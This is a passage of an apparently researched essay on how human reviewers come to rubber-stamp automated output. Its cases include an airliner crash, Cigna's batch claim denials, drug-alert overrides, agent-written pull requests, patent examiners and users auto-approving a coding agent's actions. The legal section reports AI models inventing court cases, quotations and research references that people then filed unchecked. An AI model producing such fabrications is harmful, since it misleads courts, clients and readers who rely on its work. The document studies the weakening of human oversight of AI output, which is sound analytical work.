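The Boeing 737-800 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. Its autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally uses the left one. As flight 1951 approached Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, the left altimeter showed a height of −8 feet without registering a fault. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown. The autopilot, which was using the working right altimeter, kept raising the nose to hold the descent path as the aircraft slowed. The aircraft lost lift and crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

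According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010), the plane's speed fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. The pilots could have seen this on their speed indicator, whose frame changed colour and began to flash at 126 knots, but nobody reacted until the stall warning went off at 460 feet. The first officer then pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back. The crew applied full thrust nine seconds after the warning began, which was too late to recover.

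For about 24 seconds before the warning, nobody was watching the speed closely. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal descent path, so the crew expected it to slow down and descend, and the loss of thrust looked normal. They were still working through the landing checklist, and the captain was teaching the first officer, who was on his 17th supervised flight with the airline. A third pilot was there to notice anything the other two missed. He had pointed out the altimeter error, but as the speed fell he was passing messages between the captain and the cabin crew.

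The pilots' workload explains the lapse at least as well as too much trust in the autothrottle does. All three had other tasks, as did the people who missed failures in the 1993 monitoring experiment. Each pilot may also have assumed that another was watching, though nobody can now ask them. A laboratory that adds a third reviewer to an AI-written analysis gains little if that reviewer is also busy with other tasks.

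The crew could have avoided the crash without noticing the speed. The airline's rules told pilots to abandon a landing in poor visibility if they hadn't finished preparing by 1,000 feet. Going around would have used some fuel and taken a few more minutes. The rule is valuable because even busy people can easily tell that they haven't finished their checks. A reviewer could follow a similar rule and withhold approval from any analysis whose code they haven't run by the deadline, even if nothing looks wrong.

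The crew couldn't have worked out what the altimeter error would do, because their manuals and training didn't explain it. But in 2004 Boeing's safety board had discussed two incidents in which a negative altimeter reading put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board decided this wasn't a safety problem, partly because pilots would get enough warning to step in. Boeing was relying on pilots to catch a fault it hadn't told them about. A developer that releases an AI research system because scientists will check its output makes the same kind of assumption, and should at least tell the scientists where the system is known to fail.

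### Cigna's batch denials

The shipping company and the airline wanted their crews to catch errors, but it is less clear that the American health insurer Cigna wanted this from the doctors who signed its refusals to pay. Regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

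Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. It selected mismatched claims for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna's doctors could have opened the patient's file, which makes a sensible decision possible but doesn't guarantee one. One patient, himself a physician, had bone pain and took a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor did open the file but upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

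Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial normally could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, when Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a proper review cost $200, Cigna could profit from adding the test only if its doctors skipped the review that their signatures implied. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that manual review would be inefficient.

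The doctors also had too many cases to check properly. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full-time for the two months. One doctor signed 121,000 denials in that period, which would have taken ten years at that rate. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

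Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software, not AI, which it used for about 50 low-cost procedures after patients had received them. Denials through PxDx were less than 1% of all its claims. On its website, Cigna says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that a patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, Cigna says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

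This reply is more convincing about harm than about whether doctors reviewed the claims. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's published policies, and some probably resulted from nothing worse than a wrong code. But nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, and Cigna hasn't given a different figure in its public replies. If the decision only requires matching codes, a doctor's signature adds only the appearance of medical judgment.

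In March 2025, Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, let patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them, because its plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, Courthouse News reported. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them refile. The ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and the trial was then scheduled for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

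Asking whether a careful person in the same job could have done the check is one way to distinguish misplaced trust from an approval that the organisation has made meaningless. The Royal Majesty's second officer could have compared the two receivers in a minute without neglecting anything else, but a Cigna doctor with 60,000 denials a month could not have read the files. That doctor may not have trusted the software at all. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they thought the system was unfair to patients, so a survey of trust in automation would have missed the problem.

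The remedies differ too. Seeing the GPS fail in training might well have changed how the officers worked, but it would not have helped the doctors, who needed fewer claims, more colleagues, or permission to leave claims unsigned. Most cases involve some of both problems, and the NTSB blamed the bridge equipment's design and the company's training as well as the officers.

### Invented legal citations

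Lawyers who file citations invented by AI usually have more control over their work than Cigna's doctors did, and they are personally answerable for it. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He ruled that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

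Looking up a case by name in a free database takes about a minute. Reading the decision to check that it supports the argument may take half an hour. Skipping even the first step can be expensive for the lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance dispute removed a lawyer from the case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered that lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The economic explanation for skipped checks, that the reviewer bears little of the harm, therefore fits these lawyers poorly unless they thought an error very unlikely.

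Lawyers had little reason to trust AI-produced citations. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Magesh and colleagues found that specialised legal research tools gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these tools retrieve real documents before answering. But a made-up citation has the same format as a real one, and lawyers are used to citations from someone who has looked up the case.

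People who know the risks of AI can still fail to check its output. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, told the court that his brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. He admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI and hadn't verified the citations. He then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The judge ordered him, not the firm, to pay $2,500.

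This lawyer knew when he filed the correction that the AI had made mistakes in the same document, so trust in the AI is a poor explanation for what he did. More likely, he fixed the fault that the other side could easily point to and avoided the slower work of reading the cases. Researchers can respond to a referee in the same way, for instance by deleting a reference that doesn't exist but keeping the claim it was supposed to support. They have many opportunities to do this. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that research papers from 2025 contain about 147,000 invented references.

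Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

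If he is right, the decline doesn't show that lawyers are checking more. A lawyer who files unread AI text appears in the database only if the AI invents something and the court notices. With a more accurate AI, the same lawyer can keep signing unread briefs and never appear. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because a real case that the brief describes falsely still passes the one-minute search.

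### Hindsight and missing successes

An investigator who knows how a voyage ended can pick out the important clues more easily than the officer on watch, who saw them among many that didn't matter. The NTSB tried to allow for this in its investigation of the Royal Majesty grounding. Nearly two hours before the ship grounded, a fishing boat tried to radio a cruise ship at a position that was in fact the Royal Majesty's. The NTSB judged it reasonable for the second officer not to respond, because the position was about 17 miles from where he thought he was, the call didn't sound urgent, and much of the conversation was in Portuguese. It was more critical of his response to the missing buoy and the red lights, because either should have made him check his position, however the voyage ended.

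The cases are also very unrepresentative. A grounding like the Royal Majesty's happens only when the GPS fails and the officers don't check its position against another source. Every such accident will therefore involve officers who skipped the check, whether 5% or 95% of officers usually skip it. Readers can't estimate the usual rate from these four detailed reports, and more reports of the same kind wouldn't help.

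Estimating how often approval fails would also require counting the errors that people caught and the correct outputs that they rightly approved. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 denials a careful doctor would have reversed. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, but the others may find it too much trouble to dispute a bill of a few hundred dollars. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has no total number of AI-assisted filings to compare its cases with, and Hicks notes that most of the cases involve non-lawyers representing themselves. The database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered".

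Problems that people catch can also go unreported. Shortly before flight 1951 crashed, Turkish Airlines pilots had two similar incidents, which they didn't report because the fault didn't recur on the flight home and they couldn't reproduce it on the ground. The airline's safety department received 550 reports from its cockpit crews in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeter problem. Investigators learned how common it was from data that aircraft record even on routine flights. At other airlines, these recordings contained several times as many false altimeter readings as the pilots had reported.

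## Everyday records of drug alerts and code review

Hospitals and software projects keep records of routine decisions, which accident reports leave out. A prescribing system logs each warning it displays, who closed it, how many seconds they took and what reason they gave. GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, keeps every comment on a proposed change. These records cover millions of decisions.

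Logs seldom show whether the reviewer thought about a decision or whether the decision was right. To find out if it was right, someone has to judge the case again from the patient's chart or the code. Researchers have done this for many drug alerts, while the large studies of code review have mostly counted comments.

### Overridden drug alerts

A drug alert appears when a doctor orders a medicine that a program flags as risky, for instance because the patient is allergic to it or takes another drug that interacts with it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A doctor who overrides every alert unread is no longer using judgment, which is also the problem with rubber-stamping, even though overriding rejects the machine's advice.

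In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors compared the overrides with patients' charts and published guidelines. They judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The share was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. These ranges are so wide that an average would be a poor guide to any particular hospital.

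Many drug alerts are useless, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the system at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients, and that doctors overrode 95% of all alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across all drugs.

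A high share of appropriate overrides also does not prove that doctors are careful. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, prescribers overrode every one of 37,100 alerts that recommended a different dose because of a patient's kidney function, according to EHRIntelligence. Researchers judged 90.5% of these overrides appropriate. A program that closed every alert automatically would have had the same share of appropriate overrides. If that percentage holds for all 37,100, about 3,500 overrides were wrong, and the override rate cannot be used to identify them.

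Doctors who treat different alerts differently provide better evidence of judgment. In one intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only about 2% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients. Assessors judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate, but only 14% of the few overrides of the other alerts. The doctors clearly distinguished between the two kinds of alert, mostly correctly, but they may have done so by recognising the type of alert without considering the individual patient.

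Removing poor alerts may help. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices whose system had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate, a fairly good result for the group most likely to be dismissing alerts without thinking. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues list five studies that looked for harm, and all five found more of it when overrides were inappropriate.

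The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts are also weak evidence. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of interaction alerts, most often saying they would monitor the patient as recommended. Choosing this reason from a menu takes a second, and the alert log doesn't record whether anyone monitored the patient.

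### Speed, volume and repetition

*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that researchers who judge alerts by their override rates assume that doctors read the alerts. It suggests that when doctors get a great many alerts, they begin to override them out of habit, prompted by the sight of the alert and with little conscious intention.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, looked for habitual dismissal of an alert in the logs of a Singapore hospital. The alert asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, which can cause infection. It appeared 66,049 times, and the doctors dismissed it 91% of the time. They did so within three seconds in 72.5% of cases and within one second in 13%, which is hardly long enough to read it. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds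 at the 60th.

The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength, H, which starts at zero and changes after every alert:

new H = H + α × (a − H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast habits form. With α = 0.05, twenty dismissals in a row raise H to 0.64. When a doctor's H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. Each doctor was compared with themselves, so lasting differences between doctors can't explain the result.

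Wang and colleagues conclude that dismissal is a habit that reinforces itself. That is plausible, but H is only a weighted average of the doctor's past choices, and a doctor who consistently had a good reason to dismiss the alert would produce the same log. The alert reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone answered it, so doctors saw it about eight times per patient on average. A doctor who closes it in a second the eighth time may just remember it. The alert can also appear at a bad moment, when the doctor has opened the record for something else. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* explained, "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." Even so, each dismissal left the question about the catheter unanswered.

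Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, found similar speeds for 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Their data exclude drug-interaction alerts, which the system couldn't time. Staff closed 67% of alerts about hospital inpatients in under three seconds. They spent a median of 5.2 seconds on safety alerts and 2.6 seconds on the rest. When the clinics introduced a new blood pressure alert, the median time fell from 10 seconds to 6 by the third month and then stayed there. Elias and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the alerts and made a decision within those few seconds.

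Lack of time can't explain most of this haste at Duke. The median user saw 12 alerts a month, so spending half a minute on each would have taken six minutes. In Naito's model, that puts the coverage ratio for reading well above one. The busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts a month, which would take nearly an hour and a half at the same pace. Most users probably hurried because they expected the interruptions to be useless.

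In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no detectable difference.

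If the extra reminders cause the drop in acceptance, adding reminders can reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from three reminders per visit to four multiplies the number shown by 4/3 and the chance of accepting each by 0.7, so the clinician accepts about 7% fewer. An AI system that attaches several doubtful warnings to every analysis could likewise reduce the number of warnings that reviewers act on. But Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have received less relevant ones, in which case it would be sensible for them to accept a smaller share.

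They also found that acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time. This is consistent with the falling response times in Singapore and at Duke, since people can answer a familiar question faster without changing their answer. Drug alerts couldn't provide the same test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate had almost no room to fall.

### Code that AI agents write

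A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, which someone normally reviews before a maintainer merges it. Approving one written by an AI agent means accepting the AI's work, so it resembles approving AI-produced research more closely than overriding an alert does. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked. They found no recorded review for 61%. Of the 12,975 with a review, 59% had comments only from AI systems and 10% had comments only from people.

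Judging by these figures, most AI-written code seems to get no human scrutiny. To see whether this is particular to agents' work, Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests in the repositories that had both. The table's figures for human-only review are lower than the 10% above because they are shares of all requests, while the 10% is a share of reviewed requests.

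| | Agents' requests, all repositories | Agents' requests, shared repositories | People's requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Reviewed by AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Reviewed only by people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In the shared repositories, agents' requests were slightly more likely than people's to have a review. About 30% of each had any human involvement. In the other repositories, 74% of agents' requests had no recorded review, calculated by subtracting the shared repositories from the total. The overall 61% therefore depends heavily on projects with no human-written requests in the comparison, where reviewers may neglect human-written code just as often.

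In the shared repositories, agent-written and human-written requests differed in how people reviewed them. Among reviewed requests, 8% of agent-written ones had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of human-written ones. On agent-written requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to AI agents, such as to fix an error or run a test, compared with 2% on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one.

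This suggests that people discuss agents' code less, though not necessarily that they check it less. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and a small change needs fewer comments. An instruction to an agent may also come from careful reading. Someone who tells an agent to fix a rounding error has probably found one, but the researchers' software sorted comments by their wording and would still count this as steering the agent.

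The category "human review" has the opposite problem, because it includes comments such as "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), "thanks" and "done". Duma and colleagues first tried to separate these from technical feedback, but merged the two groups because the people labelling the comments disagreed too often. A request whose only human comment is "lgtm" therefore counts towards the 30%. If a maintainer reads every line and approves the request without commenting, it counts as having no review, so neither the 61% nor the 30% measures how many requests were properly checked.

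### How the definition changes the answer

Merged pull requests are better evidence of rubber-stamping than pull requests in general, because a request that is neither reviewed nor merged hasn't been rubber-stamped. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. The share for human-written requests was steady at about that level. These figures combine many projects, so the fall could reflect individual reviewers becoming more careful or more careful projects starting to use agents.

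Even for human-written code, the two studies report very different rates. Duma and colleagues found no visible human review for 69% of it, while Agarwal and colleagues put the figure for merged requests at about 14%. The studies used different projects and definitions, and the 55-point gap between them is far larger than any difference between agents' and people's work within the shared repositories. A single percentage of "unreviewed AI code" therefore means very little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

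Agarwal and colleagues found that the result can also reverse depending on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' requests, only the developer who had started the agent examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. The second reading seems better when the purpose of review is to have someone new look at the work. But people can still review their own agent's work thoroughly, as Schwartz did in his physics project, where he directed Claude and found its worst errors.

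AI reviewers make code review records harder to interpret. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. In 84% of those, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. When a different product did the review, its first response came after a median of 1.2 minutes. A prompt, detailed review therefore no longer suggests that a person has spent time on the code. The study didn't record human reviews, so people may also have read some of these pull requests carefully.

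Companies that sell coding tools also publish review statistics from their customers. The companies choose which customers and measures to report, so the statistics are useful for suggesting what to study but not as evidence of how often reviewers skip checks.

### What reviewers report

Programmers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the respondents, 65% reported lower initial trust in AI-written requests, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving one. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44% would block an AI-written request and 19% would block a human-written one.

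Respondents also reported checking AI-written code differently. For human-written code, the most common reason to feel ready to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, only 24% chose this, and 55% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Relying less on tests makes sense when the agent also wrote them, because the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

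These are reports of what people think they do. Part of the sample came from a list of developers who had already posted review comments, so people who approve silently were less likely to be invited. Asking about the two kinds of code side by side may also have led respondents to exaggerate the difference. Rahman and colleagues note that experiments disagree on whether labelling code as AI-written changes reviewers' decisions. People may also follow a machine even when they really distrust it, as Skitka's students showed.

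Some evidence from actual reviews fits the survey. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, or that the code needed more repairs before anyone would accept it.

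*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the same 239 responses to examine when AI-written code deserves a reviewer's time. Respondents didn't reject such code outright, but they wanted a limited change with a clear rationale, checks beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after the merge. When these are missing, the reviewer has to work out what the change is for and whether it is safe, which the contributor could have done with less effort. A clear, limited change takes fewer hours to check, and a named maintainer makes someone other than the reviewer responsible for later faults.

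Some projects now put such conditions in writing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites work by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-bookmarked repositories. About three quarters of those policies required human involvement. To enforce this, a project would need a record of what the person checked, since an "lgtm" shows only that someone responded.

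## Studies that follow reviewers over time

A few studies have followed the same people or organisation for months or years while the workload grew or the time for each item shrank. This makes it possible to see whether reviewers used to check more, which a log of one month's approvals can't show.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI coding tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. By then the company labelled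 about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

AI use explains only part of the rise. A study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes among their coworkers in the same months. Its main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once and may have had other causes, but reviewers had to handle the full increase.

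The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
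| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement, but people also reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. On these percentages, the number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number without one rose from 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with Naito's model, in which reviewers have a fixed amount of time for careful review and the load outgrows it. It isn't proof, because reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, and the AI reviewers may have already made the points that people used to make. He and colleagues had no record of how long anyone spent reading.

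Reviewers don't seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He et al. compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review after the announcement. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. If deference to AI had caused the decline in commenting, AI-authored changes should have received less scrutiny than the rest. The volume of work is a better explanation, although the changes labeled as AI-authored may also have been harder to review for other reasons.

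### What stable revert rates can show

As volume grew at the company, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week after an AI-authored change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

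These figures are evidence against a collapse in quality. If silent approvals had let a lot of broken code into a product that other businesses use every day, engineers would have had to undo or fix much of it quickly.

Revert rates are much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. Code that works but is needlessly complicated may never be reverted, even if it makes every later change harder. The delay before a revert also affects the rate, because volume at this company grew by about 9% a month on average. If a fault takes three months to surface, each month's reverts come from a volume about a fifth smaller than the one He and colleagues divide them by.

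He et al. report that AI-authored pull requests were less likely to be reverts. This measures how often people used AI to undo earlier work, not how often they undid the AI's work.

Reverts would be an even worse measure in research, because a wrong formula doesn't draw complaints as quickly as a failed customer order does.

### AI research code

One company with an unusually strong push for AI may not be typical. Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source code from 224 organisations that develop AI, which is closer to AI-produced research. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. The review rate for pull requests with no trace of AI stayed at about 80%, as in early 2024, before AI agents wrote code. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower.

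That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably account for it. The review rate was far lower for "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated output, falling from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was already getting less review than other people's before they had agents, but the drop is still large, and these contributors work most like a laboratory that runs many AI researchers at once.

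Bodkin and colleagues could trace AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Some of the work counted as human was probably AI-written, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

US patent examiners provide a way to study the effect of giving reviewers less time for each item when no AI is involved. An examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions like it, and decides whether it deserves a patent, which takes 19 hours on average. The patent office expects examiners to work faster as they become more senior, so each promotion cuts the hours it allows per application by about 10% to 15%. Examiners in the top grade get about half as long as those in the lowest.

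IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) also reports that senior examiners, at grade 14, had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7, in data on 1.4 million applications. That comparison alone doesn't show that shorter review times cause the difference, because senior examiners may work on different technologies, or strict examiners may be more likely to quit before reaching grade 14.

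Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After promotions that reduced the time they were allotted per application, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were of below-average quality.

As in Wang and colleagues' study of alerts, comparing people with themselves rules out lasting differences between them. A change in patent law in a particular year can't explain the pattern either, because examiners are promoted on different dates. Growing experience is harder to rule out because it comes with promotion, but it builds up gradually, while the hours fall all at once. In a comment to the patent office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) separated the effects of experience and promotion by plotting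 grant rates against years of experience within each grade.

The quality of the extra patents matters because a higher grant rate could be an improvement. If promoted examiners granted more patents because they had become better at recognising good inventions, the extra patents should have been about as good as the others.

Promotion to grade 14 changes the hours and also ends the requirement that a more senior examiner review an examiner's decisions. Some of the change at that step may therefore come from losing supervision, but this can't explain changes at the earlier promotions, where supervision continued.

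Patent examiners approve more applications when hurried partly because of the rules. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the patent office presumes an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must find grounds to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding them grants the patent. A laboratory creates the same presumption if it expects reviewers either to find a fault in an AI-written analysis or to sign it. It could reverse the presumption by withholding approval until the reviewer has reproduced the main result. Journal referees can often reject a paper without proving it wrong, so time pressure might make some of them harsher.

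The examiners' work is quite similar to research review. An expert reads a long technical document, searches for earlier versions of the idea, and makes a judgment that may not be checked again for years. A person wrote the application, so the examiner has no machine author to defer to. The study therefore shows that a shortage of time is enough to make approval less careful, even without automation bias.

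The decline was also gradual. Examiners with half the time still rejected many applications, so the evidence doesn't show a particular number of hours below which examiners stop exercising judgment. This may not hold for a reviewer who has ten minutes instead of ten hours, since nobody can do even a shortened literature search in that time.

AI may now put patent examiners under more pressure. Naito cites figures showing that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If patent offices respond by giving examiners less time per application, the American results suggest they will grant more weak patents.

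### Colonoscopy after months with AI

Reviewers may also become worse at checking when AI does part of it for them. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. Doctors used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

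Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed over the six months. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried or been more tired, and the patients may have differed. With AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first period. Other trials have generally found that such systems help doctors find more, so either the patients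 had fewer adenomas or something besides dependence on AI was making the doctors less thorough.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to highlight something, and stopped searching as actively. A habit like that might disappear after a few weeks without AI, but the study didn't follow them long enough to test this.

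The study is a reason to test research reviewers' unaided performance from time to time. A physicist who has let an AI system do the algebra for several months may be slower to notice a wrong sign when checking its work by hand. The colonoscopy results make this plausible but don't show how large the effect would be. Colonoscopy also requires spotting something within seconds as it crosses a screen, while a physicist can recheck a derivation as often as necessary.

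### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user by default to approve actions such as editing a file or running a command, but users can let it proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. Anthropic found that this share rises with experience and passes 40% by about the 750th session.

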